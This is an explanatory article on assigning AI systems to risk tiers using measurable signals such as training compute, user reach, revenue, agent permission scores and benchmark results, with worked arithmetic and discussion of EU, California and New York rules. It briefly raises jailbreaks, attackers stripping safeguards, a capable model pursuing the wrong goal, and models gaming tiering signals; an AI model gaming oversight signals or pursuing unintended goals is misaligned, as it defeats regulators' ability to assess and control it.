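# Sorting deployed AI systems into risk tiers from a few measured signals

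## What it means to assign a risk tier from a few signals

A risk tier is a class of AI systems that have a similar level of risk and are therefore subject to the same duties, checks or limits. Regulators, AI companies and the firms that use their products all set up tiers. Most of them sort systems by a few quantities that are easy to measure, such as the computation used to train the underlying model, the number of people who use the system, its score on a test, the permissions it holds, or the rate at which it misbehaves. Each of these quantities is a signal, used as a proxy for the risk of harm, which is harder to measure.

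### Why systems get unequal duties

One reason for tiers is to keep regulation proportionate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, starts from the principle that the burden a government puts on a firm should match the risk the firm creates and leave the firm able to comply and innovate. Older fields of regulation work this way. The US Fair Labor Standards Act exempts businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue from its record-keeping duties, and the Dodd-Frank Act puts banks with $250 billion or more in assets under closer supervision by the Federal Reserve.

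The other reason is a shortage of inspectors. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. A Commission official quoted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) said the office has 145 staff, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that only about 35 people there work on enforcement. She concluded that they should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

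Screening means using a simple check on many systems to decide which few to examine closely. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes an example. On 29 August 2026, less than a month after its enforcement powers took effect, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. One batch went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training content nor joined informal talks with the Office. A missing document is one of the easiest signals for a regulator to check. Where the companies' answers fall short, the Office may evaluate a model itself, which takes far more work.

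### The parts of a tiering scheme

A tiering scheme has four parts: a population of systems, one or more signals, a rule that turns the signals into a tier, and a consequence for each tier.

A statement such as "5% of systems are in the top tier" means little unless the reader knows who counted the systems and what they left out. Published counts differ even for a single inventory, the US Office of Management and Budget's list of AI uses across federal agencies. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, up 105% in a year, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counts 41 agencies and growth of 69%. Only 1,818 of the 3,611 uses had reached deployment or a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Changes in reporting also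 affect the totals. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, but a NASA spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that actual use had not changed much. She attributed the increase to fuller reporting, including research projects that the agency had previously left out.

The rule compares signals with thresholds, the values at which a system moves from one tier to another. Two July 2026 schemes for AI agents (systems that plan and act through software tools with some independence) show how much the rule matters.

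*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) sets out a tiering scheme for firms that build their own agents. A reviewer scores the agent 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high) on up to twelve dimensions, including the reversibility of its actions, the sensitivity of its data, the length of its memory, the range of systems it can reach and the number of people a failure would affect. The reviewer also places the agent on a five-level autonomy scale, from a user who directs every action to a user who can only watch. A single 3 or the top autonomy level puts the agent in the high tier. Otherwise, a 2 on any dimension makes it medium, and only an agent that scores 1 on every dimension can be low.

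Liu and colleagues chose this rule so that averaging could not hide a serious risk. They also compute an average, with a cut-off at 1.5, to separate medium from low. In the rule as they state it, the average never changes the outcome, because an agent with all ones averages exactly 1 and an agent with a single 2 is already medium. A rule of this kind can also put many agents in the top tier even when few score 3 on any one dimension. If a tenth of a firm's agents scored 3 on each dimension, and the twelve scores were independent, 72% of the agents would land in the high tier (1 − 0.9¹²). Real scores probably move together, which would lower the figure. Liu and colleagues demonstrate ARC on an illustrative example, which cannot show how many top-tier agents are actually dangerous.

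*Recursive Governance* (2026) adds the signals up instead. Its score is

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

where I is the agent's impact, A its autonomy and T the risk from the tools it can use. The product I × A can reach 50 and T can reach 20, so the highest possible score is 38. Scores of 28.5 and above (75% of the maximum) fall in Tier 1, the most serious; scores below 15.2 (40%) fall in Tier 3. The tool term contributes at most 8 points, so tools alone can never lift an agent out of the lowest tier.

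An agent with modest impact (3 out of 10), little autonomy (2 out of 5) and the riskiest possible set of tools, including access to third-party systems, scores 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 20 = 11.6 under *Recursive Governance*, which puts it in the lowest tier. Under ARC, access to third-party systems scores a 3, which alone puts the same agent in the highest tier. The two rules reflect different guesses about whether a dangerous tool is still dangerous when it is used in a cautious workflow.

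Any threshold also divides a continuous quantity, so an agent at 28.4 is hardly safer than one at 28.5. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, recommends safety buffers below each threshold, so that a borderline system goes into the higher tier. The buffer should be as wide as the likely measurement error, and wider near the most serious tiers.

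A system's tier determines which safeguards it needs. ARC calls for documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs in the low tier, a kill switch and closer monitoring in the medium tier, and measures such as third-party validation in the high tier. FedScoop notes that a use labeled "high-impact" in the federal inventory must meet minimum risk management practices in order to operate. Caputo and colleagues define a tier as a category of expected harm with responses settled in advance, which forces a company to decide what it will not accept before it has a product in that tier. They describe two ways to set the responses. A regulator can require particular safeguards for a tier whatever they cost, or it can let the company choose any mix that reduces the risk enough. Required safeguards may suit a period when the science of safeguards is young and regulators do not trust companies to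 weigh cost against risk.

A system can be in a high risk tier without being banned. *Recursive Governance* separates an agent's tier from the decision to quarantine it, and agents are quarantined only when failures elsewhere spread to them. If being in the top tier were enough to trigger quarantine, every agent in that tier would stop working on its first day.

### Risk, and the difference between a model and a system

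Risk is the likelihood of harm times its severity. An agent with a 1-in-10 chance per year of causing a $100,000 loss therefore carries the same risk as one with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 million loss, $10,000 a year. Some people would still worry more about the rare large loss, so safety engineers often show likelihood and severity separately in a matrix. Caputo and colleagues give an example in which society accepts an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one, but rejects a 95% chance of the insignificant harm and a 5% chance of the serious one. They concede that some harms, such as damage to fundamental rights, are hard to quantify this way. For those they propose tiers based on written scenarios or, where scenarios also fail, on capability alone.

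A model has capabilities on its own, but its risk depends on where it is deployed. A deployed system consists of the model, its scaffold (the software that supplies tools, memory and instructions), its safeguards and its connections to other systems. It runs in a deployment context, which includes its users, permissions and domain. The same model can power a tool that summarises public documents and an agent that pays invoices. The two systems have the same training compute, which is a property of the model, but completely different permissions, which are set for each system.

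*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains why tests of a model before release are incomplete. Testers mostly work in controlled environments, the same input can produce different outputs, and real users interact with the system in ways that no tester tried. The servers, tools, filters and users around a model also give attackers more points of entry.

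The risk can change while the model stays the same. Caputo and colleagues give as examples the discovery of a new jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's refusals), the arrival of a skilled malicious group, and better scaffolds that make an old model more capable. They would therefore assign a provisional tier before training, check it during and after training, and revisit it after release. Safeguards can move a system down a tier, but an extremely capable system may still belong in the unacceptable tier if attackers can remove them.

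### Three properties of a signal

Bommasani and colleagues compare possible signals by determination time, measurability and external verifiability.

A signal's determination time is the earliest point at which anyone can know its value. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, does well on this measure because developers can estimate it before training begins. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOP) and need the figure for their own budgets. Knowing the value early gives a company time to prepare and makes more duties possible. A regulator can hardly require careful handling of training data from a developer who learns only after release that the rule applies.

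How measurable a signal is depends on how hard it is to measure and how much people agree on the method. Reach, the number of people or businesses that use a model directly or through products built on it, is difficult on both counts. The developer of an open model, which anyone can download and run, may have no idea how many users it has. Even for a closed model, someone must decide whether a person who talks to an airline's chatbot counts as a user of the model it runs on.

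External verifiability means that outsiders can check a signal's value. An outside evaluator with access to a model can rerun a test for dangerous capabilities, but the size of the training dataset may be impossible to observe from outside. Bommasani and colleagues point to New York, where firms decided for themselves whether an AI rule covered them and very few visibly complied. The federal inventory has a similar weakness because agencies report their own uses, and some offices, according to Brookings, are unsure what to report. FedScoop found that the number of "high-impact" uses disclosed varies substantially between agencies. Some of that variation must reflect real differences in their work, but an outsider cannot easily tell how much.

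The earliest available signals tend to measure harm least directly. Compute is known before a model exists, but it doesn't show how people will use the model. Incident reports describe harm only after it has happened. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to start with the purpose of the rule, choose a signal that fits it, and only then make concessions to practicality. They also want regulators to be able to replace a signal, since updating its threshold may not be enough.

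### The arithmetic of screening

A signal can sort systems badly even if it is early, measurable and verifiable. Sensitivity and specificity describe how well it sorts. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous systems that the signal flags, and specificity is the share of harmless systems that it leaves unflagged. The result of the sorting also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all systems that are dangerous.

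Suppose a register lists 1,000 deployed agents, of which 20 are dangerous, a base rate of 2%. "Dangerous" here means that a full inspection, with access to a system's internals, records, safeguards and staff, would put the agent in the highest tier. A signal with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 18 of the 20 dangerous agents and 98 of the 980 harmless ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
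|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 116 flagged agents, 18 are dangerous, or about 16%. Two dangerous agents go unflagged. In general, the dangerous share of the flagged group is

(sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

and the base rate has a large effect on it. If 200 of the 1,000 agents were dangerous, the same signal would be right about 69% of the agents it flagged. If only 2 were dangerous, it would be right about fewer than 2% of them.

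Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The signal classifies 900 agents correctly, while a regulator who flagged none would classify 980 correctly but miss every high-risk one.

The signal is still useful to an inspectorate. The 116 flagged agents include 18 dangerous ones, whereas 116 agents chosen at random would include two or three. A regulator with staff for only 40 inspections would find about six of the 20 dangerous agents by choosing at random from the flagged group. With a lower threshold that gives 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity, the signal would flag 19 dangerous agents, but also 196 harmless ones. Whether the lower threshold is better depends on what happens to flagged agents. Sending them a questionnaire would make the false alarms a nuisance, but suspending them would take 196 useful products off the market.

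The table also shows the true number of dangerous agents in each row, which no regulator knows. Finding that number requires inspecting unflagged agents as well as flagged ones, and the missed cases are rare. If an inspector randomly chose and inspected 100 of the 884 unflagged agents, there would be a nearly 80% chance of finding neither of the two dangerous ones, and the inspector might conclude that the signal flags every dangerous agent.

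### Where the views divide

Some people would sort systems by training compute, reach and revenue, because scale limits how much damage a model can do and regulators can work with such figures. Others would use a few tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. A third group would sort by use, permissions and human oversight, since the same model can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. Others give most weight to monitoring behaviour in use, where failures appear that nobody thought to test for. Critics of all such sorting hold that signals cannot replace full inspection, because what makes a system dangerous is often missing from any short list of numbers. These groups disagree over how much can be learned about risk from a few signals, how easily companies or their models can game them, and whether a tier assigned in one setting holds in another.

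## Sorting by training compute, reach and revenue

The EU, California and New York start with size when they single out general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks) for extra duties. They measure size by the number of operations used to train a model, the number of users it reaches or the developer's revenue. Supporters of this approach argue that size is a good way to decide which models a regulator should look at first, but they rarely claim that a model is dangerous because it is large.

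### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make a detailed case for sorting by training compute. It rests on scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how a model's loss, or prediction error, falls as training compute increases. Models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goal. People also use it more widely and rely on it more, so its mistakes have larger effects.

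Compute has practical advantages over signals that track risk more closely. Developers can estimate it before training starts, whereas test results and user counts aren't available until the model exists. A regulator can therefore require protection against theft while training is still under way. The estimate is also easy to make, and outsiders can check it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) points out that cloud companies charge for chips by the hour, so they can work out a customer's total FLOP without seeing the customer's data.

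Training cost also rises with compute. On optimistic assumptions about rental prices, Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million at 10²⁶. A threshold in that range exempts most universities and small companies.

Regulators in other fields work in two steps. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it carries out a full ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create for society. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use training compute for the first step. Regulators would look at models above a compute threshold, then evaluate them more closely to determine which safeguards they need.

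Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, defend compute and cost thresholds by considering which rules apply to developers above them. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. A ban on deploying certain models is substantive, and its benefits and drawbacks need careful weighing. A duty to register large models is a process rule. If the threshold is badly placed, some companies register unnecessarily, but Casper and colleagues consider that burden negligible compared with what the government learns. They add that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments have agencies that can evaluate AI systems well.

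Training compute would be a poor basis for a decision with heavier consequences. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) rejects using it to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, because compute is such an imperfect proxy for risk.

### Estimating training compute

A dense model uses all of its parameters, the numbers it adjusts during training, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that it processes. For such a model,

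training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

A dense model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens has a training compute of 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is more than twice a threshold of 10²⁵ and less than a quarter of a threshold of 10²⁶. With the same number of parameters, the model would cross the lower threshold at about 8.3 trillion tokens and the higher one at about 83 trillion.

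For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the parameters used. If a 200-billion-parameter model used only 40 billion per token, training it on the same data would take 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

A second method estimates training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their maximum speed, the time they ran and the share of that speed they achieved. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. The 200-billion-parameter dense model would therefore need about 127,000 chip-weeks at full speed. At 40% of full speed, 25,000 chips would take about 13 weeks.

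In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers report both estimates, since a large gap between them may reveal an error or a false declaration. They also recommend investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. A developer who never declares a training run is harder to catch. Cloud companies hold records that could help, but Erben and colleagues find it unclear whether the EU's AI Act gives regulators the authority to see them.

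Developers and regulators must also agree on what to count. After the main training run, or pre-training, developers refine a model through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler would leave out the compute used for this later work. In 2024 it usually amounted to around 1% of pre-training compute, and other companies often fine-tune a model many times after its release, so the total would need constant updating. The introductory text of the EU's AI Act includes it, along with the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic training data. Erben and colleagues also favour broad counting, and their evidence shows that the 2024 figure quickly became outdated. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. A model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training is below the EU threshold on that count alone, but if post-training takes a fifth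 of the total compute, including it brings the model to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold.

### The thresholds in law

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model can enter the top tier, "systemic risk", in two ways. The first is by having high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has these capabilities. The provider can contest the presumption with evidence that its model does not pose systemic risk.

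The second route is a decision by the European Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, the compute, the results of capability tests and the number of registered end-users. Another criterion is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market. The law presumes such an impact once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Unlike the compute presumption, this one settles only a single criterion and does not by itself place a model in the systemic-risk tier.

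A provider in this tier must evaluate its model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. Although these duties go well beyond registration, Heim and Koessler think the scheme mostly fits their idea of a filter, because the code of practice that supplements the law can match safeguards to evaluation results.

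In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the 10²⁶ threshold reappeared in state law.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. All of these developers must publish information about their new models and report critical safety incidents. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027,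 combines the same compute and revenue thresholds. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, used a threshold of $100 million in compute spending instead of a revenue threshold.

Revenue is a poor measure of what a model can do. It indicates how much compliance work a company can afford and, loosely, how many customers would be affected by a failure. A well-funded laboratory with a very capable model and nothing yet to sell would escape California's heavier duties. The reason to accept that gap is that compute keeps getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a $70 million training run would cost about $10 million after six years, and a threshold based on compute alone would cover much smaller companies.

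### Reach, and the risk below the frontier

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published six external studies in October 2025 on how to classify general-purpose models. They informed the Commission's guidelines for providers, but their conclusions are the outside experts' own. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) is the one on reach.

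They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. That includes someone who types a question into a chatbot but not someone who reads an AI-written article. Counting indirect exposure would put every internet user within reach of every major model and make the measure useless.

Röttger and colleagues propose that each company hosting a model report monthly how many of its users sent that model more than a minimum number of requests. For websites without registration, the company would count internet addresses, which is less exact because one person can use several. Counting is harder still when people reach the model through an API, the connection that lets other software call a model, because one API customer may be a company whose own chatbot serves millions of people. The proposal would therefore require that customer to report its users as well, even though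 this would count some people twice.

The method also covers open models because the hosts do the reporting. Downloads and social media mentions are poor public substitutes because they do not show how many people use a model in a given month. A survey would also fail because most ChatGPT users do not know which model or version they are using.

Röttger and colleagues include reach because widely used models can influence what a society believes. A chatbot may present one side of a political question more favourably, reinforce a gender stereotype or repeat an error about climate change. If such a bias changes the mind of one user in 1,000, it affects 10 people when the model has 10,000 users and 50,000 people when it has 50 million. A model can have this effect without advanced capabilities or misuse. Röttger and colleagues do not think reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe. They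 regard its harms as less severe than those they associate with frontier capabilities, but almost certainly already under way.

On this argument, reach is a useful addition to compute because the two signals pick up different risks. But the duties may not fit the risks that reach picks up. Protecting a model's parameters from theft does nothing about political bias, although a duty to assess and document risks could cover it. A reach criterion would also bring in more providers and require inspectors with different skills, and the AI Office already has few staff.

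The right threshold is also unknown, because there is almost no public data on how many people in the EU use each model. Röttger and colleagues suggest collecting reports for several months before setting one, but leave open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand those reports. They expect the threshold to be in the millions of users.

### How well compute tracks risk

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support a fixed threshold. Better data and training methods let small models overtake large ones. She points out that Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters.

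Training compute also depends on the number of training tokens, however. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. Llama therefore took roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP and Falcon 3.8 × 10²⁴, about five times as much. Ranking by compute still puts the two models in the wrong order, but both are below 10²⁵, so neither the EU nor any US state would have put them in different tiers. The example would be stronger evidence against a filter if a model below the threshold had outperformed the models above it.

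Hooker's criticism of the thresholds is harder to answer. No government has explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ rather than another number. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody can easily tell whether a threshold is in the right place. Some of the risks that grow with scale, such as toxic text and the leaking of memorised personal data, are already present in models trained with far less compute than either threshold.

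Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. If each were 0.8 and nothing else connected the four quantities, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. They object that Hooker's essay neglects the purpose of a threshold, which is to select models for further scrutiny.

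As algorithms improve, developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability, so models below a fixed threshold gradually acquire the abilities it was meant to catch. That is a reason to lower the threshold. Meanwhile, the compute that developers use for notable models has grown at least fourfold a year, or tenfold in about 20 months. A threshold that once caught a handful of leading models soon catches many older and weaker ones as well, which is a reason to raise it.

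Whether to raise or lower the compute threshold depends on what the regulator wants to find. Erben and colleagues think compute works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time. They recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year, and they also describe a threshold that would stay at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Hooker also prefers a moving threshold, set at a percentile of the models released each year, and would combine compute with other measures in an index. Critics and defenders of compute thresholds therefore disagree less on this point than the titles of their papers suggest. A regulator who wants to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability would have to lower the threshold instead, and would soon have far more models to examine.

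### Compute spent after pre-training

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds by arguing that the leading language models have consistently been those with the most training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reported a prominent exception in September 2025. It estimated that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI had put more effort into post-training, which at the time gave larger gains for the money. OpenAI has not published the compute totals.

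In 2024 Heim and Koessler cited evidence that improvements after pre-training could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A fivefold gain would make the example model with 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP perform like one with 1.2 × 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler did not expect such methods to let a model skip several generations, partly because some work better on larger models. They proposed a safety buffer of about one order of magnitude below the threshold to allow for future improvements.

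The GPT-5 case is a weaker objection to a low threshold than to a high one. A developer can use less compute than it did for its previous model and still be well above 10²⁵. The margin is much smaller at 10²⁶, the threshold that Erben and colleagues favor and the US states already use. A leading model that relied heavily on post-training could fall below that threshold, and the regulator would then learn of it only after release.

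Users can also add compute when they run a model, for instance by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below the threshold as powerful as those above it. The gain has limits, since a GPT-4-level model might not be able to make good use of most of a 100,000-fold increase. But if the threshold counted this compute, a model's total would depend on how each customer used it, and the developer would lose the advantage of knowing the total in advance.

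### Harm from small models

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) argues that rules for high-compute models leave serious gaps. He collected benchmark results for more than 5,000 open models and averaged each model's scores on six tests. The number of parameters a model needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year.

He then estimated the computing needed to run campaigns of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and sexual extortion. He based each campaign on a historical case, broke it into text, image and audio tasks, and measured how much each task needed. Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer hardware. Ten Nvidia V100 chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would cover even the highest estimates.

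Puri's calculation shows that the computing is affordable, but not that the campaigns would succeed. He assumed models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and concedes that nobody has fully proved such models are good enough and that developers may have tuned models to do well on benchmarks. Other studies he cites give some support to his concern. In one, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group.

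Models of this size can easily fall below a compute threshold. A dense model with 30 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about a quarter of the EU threshold. A lower threshold could include such models, but Heim and Koessler warn that a threshold set below the frontier is the most likely to burden developers whose models turn out to be harmless. Limits on chips and their use have a similar drawback. Puri found that common business and research tasks, such as predicting protein structures and training recommendation engines, need more computing than the harmful campaigns do.

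### What the filter argument covers

The defenders' main reply to all these objections is that a filter only decides who gets a closer look. This is a good answer to the complaint that compute thresholds flag harmless models, provided the next step is a form or a short evaluation. The developer can then soon show that its model is safe, and the mistake does little harm. The reply is weaker under the EU's scheme, where crossing the threshold brings substantial duties until the provider successfully contests the presumption.

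The reply does not address dangerous models that the filter misses, because nobody examines them afterwards. The defenders rely on other rules to cover these models. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ under Annex XIII, and Heim and Koessler expect most AI requirements to have nothing to do with compute. Fraud is a crime regardless of the size of the model used. These rules reduce the gap, but someone has to notice a model before it can be designated, and criminal law usually applies after the harm is done.

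Training compute also sorts models, but much of the risk depends on how people deploy them. Suppose the 1,000 agents in the register run on 40 models. Six of those models were trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and they power 700 of the agents, including 16 of the 20 dangerous ones.

| | Dangerous agents | Harmless agents | Total | Dangerous share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on the 6 models above 10²⁵ FLOP | 16 | 684 | 700 | 2.3% |
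| Built on the 34 models below it | 4 | 296 | 300 | 1.3% |

The threshold works well here for choosing which models to examine. A regulator can examine six instead of 40 and cover the ones behind 80% of the dangerous agents. But the threshold is almost useless for choosing agents, because it flags 700 of them and only 2.3% of those are dangerous, compared with 2% of the whole register.

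## Sorting by a few tests of capability and safety

Training compute gives only a rough idea of what a model can do, so supporters of capability tests would rather measure capability directly. A test reflects gains from better data, better algorithms and later reinforcement learning, which a FLOP count largely misses. It can therefore identify a small model that performs like a large one, or a large model that is weaker than its compute suggests. EU law already leans towards testing. Article 51 of the EU AI Act includes "indicators and benchmarks" among the tools for judging high-impact capabilities, and its compute threshold creates only a presumption.

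A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Nobody can test a model on everything people might use it for, so the argument for benchmarks depends on the claim that a model's scores on a few of them predict its performance on many other tasks.

### Why a few scores may be enough

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) examined this claim with 77 open models from 21 families. A family is a set of models that a developer trains in a similar way at different sizes. They collected each model's scores on benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills, and applied principal component analysis (PCA) to them.

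PCA replaces many correlated measurements with a few combined ones. It treats each model as a point in a space with one axis for each benchmark. If models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, the points form a long, thin cloud. PCA finds the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's position along that direction is its score on the first principal component. The second component is the direction in which the cloud is longest at right angles to the first. Each component accounts for a share of the total variance, or spread, between the models.

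Ruan and colleagues found that the first component explained nearly 80% of the variance in their data, and the first three together about 97%. They interpreted the first as general capability because it was a weighted average of all the benchmarks. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflected programming. They cite an earlier study in which a single factor explained 85% of performance on two public leaderboards, and another in which it took three factors to explain 82% on a broader benchmark.

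They also found how general capability relates to training compute. Within a family,

capability ≈ θ × log(compute) + ν

where θ and ν are constants for that family. The fit was close, with R² (the share of variation that the line explains) above 0.9. But the constants differ between families, because some developers turn compute into capability more efficiently than others. A compute threshold ignores this difference, while a test captures it. *Observational Scaling Laws* also used simple benchmark scores from models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the method predicts performance more accurately than compute or parameter counts do.

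This is good evidence that a few tests are a better proxy for capability than compute is. Ruan and colleagues did not measure harm, so their results don't show that the tests are a better proxy for that too.

### From benchmark scores to a tier

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) turns this finding into a rule for sorting models into tiers. It is another of the six external studies that the Joint Research Centre published.

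The regulator first chooses the benchmarks. They should be varied, since a set of mathematics tests would measure only mathematical ability. They should also be widely accepted, public, unsaturated and cheap to run, taking at most roughly $1,000 and three days of one person's work. Hobbhahn and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the three most capable models score within one percentage point of the maximum.

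They suggest six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, and GPQA-diamond has questions that can take an expert more than 30 minutes. MATH-level-5 contains hard mathematics problems, and HumanEval tests programming. The other two are shortened versions of SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, which test how well a model works as an agent on software and machine-learning tasks.

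The regulator then builds a table of many models' scores and standardises each column by subtracting the benchmark's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, a benchmark with widely spread scores would dominate the result. PCA on the standardised table gives each benchmark a weight, and the weighted sum of a model's standardised scores is its general score. The regulator then picks a reference model it considers borderline and uses that model's general score as the cut-off.

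Here is the method applied to four invented models and three benchmarks.

| | Knowledge | Mathematics | Coding | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 46% | 22% | 46% | −2.4 |
| Model B | 58% | 54% | 58% | −0.1 |
| Model C | 62% | 46% | 74% | 0.7 |
| Model D | 74% | 78% | 62% | 1.8 |

The means are 60, 50 and 60, and the standard deviations are 10, 20 and 10. Model D's mathematics score therefore becomes (78 − 50) ÷ 20 = 1.4. Its knowledge score also becomes 1.4, and its coding score 0.2. PCA gives weights of 0.63 for knowledge, 0.60 for mathematics and 0.49 for coding, which counts least because it is the least correlated with the other two. Model D's general score is

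0.63 × 1.4 + 0.60 × 1.4 + 0.49 × 0.2 ≈ 1.8

Each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so the total is 3. The general score has a variance of 2.4, so it explains 80% of the total.

If the regulator chooses model C as the reference, the cut-off is 0.7, and models C and D are in the top tier. Suppose a fifth model scores 50% on knowledge, 30% on mathematics and 80% on coding. Its coding score is the highest of the five, but its general score is −0.25. It would go in the lower tier, even though a regulator worried about hacking would be most concerned about this model.

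### The results for 33 models

Hobbhahn and colleagues ran four of their benchmarks on 33 models. To get a model's general score, they write each of its four results as a number between 0 and 1, take the weighted sum and subtract 5.25. The weights are 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH-level-5 and 1.98 for HumanEval.

They took GPT-4o as an illustrative reference model, which put the cut-off at 0.99. Nine of the 33 models reached it.

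The first component explained 69% of the variance, the second 18% and the third 6%. The first component's share is lower than in Ruan and colleagues' study, but far above the 25% it would explain if the four benchmarks were unrelated. After standardising, the benchmarks had almost equal weights, so Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version that normalises the scores and can give each benchmark a weight of a quarter. They think this version would lose little accuracy and be easier for the public to understand.

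They would test in stages to save money. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The others would take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, and only those that also did well on these would take the remaining, more expensive tests. Based on the study's scores, 19 of the 33 models would stop after the first test.

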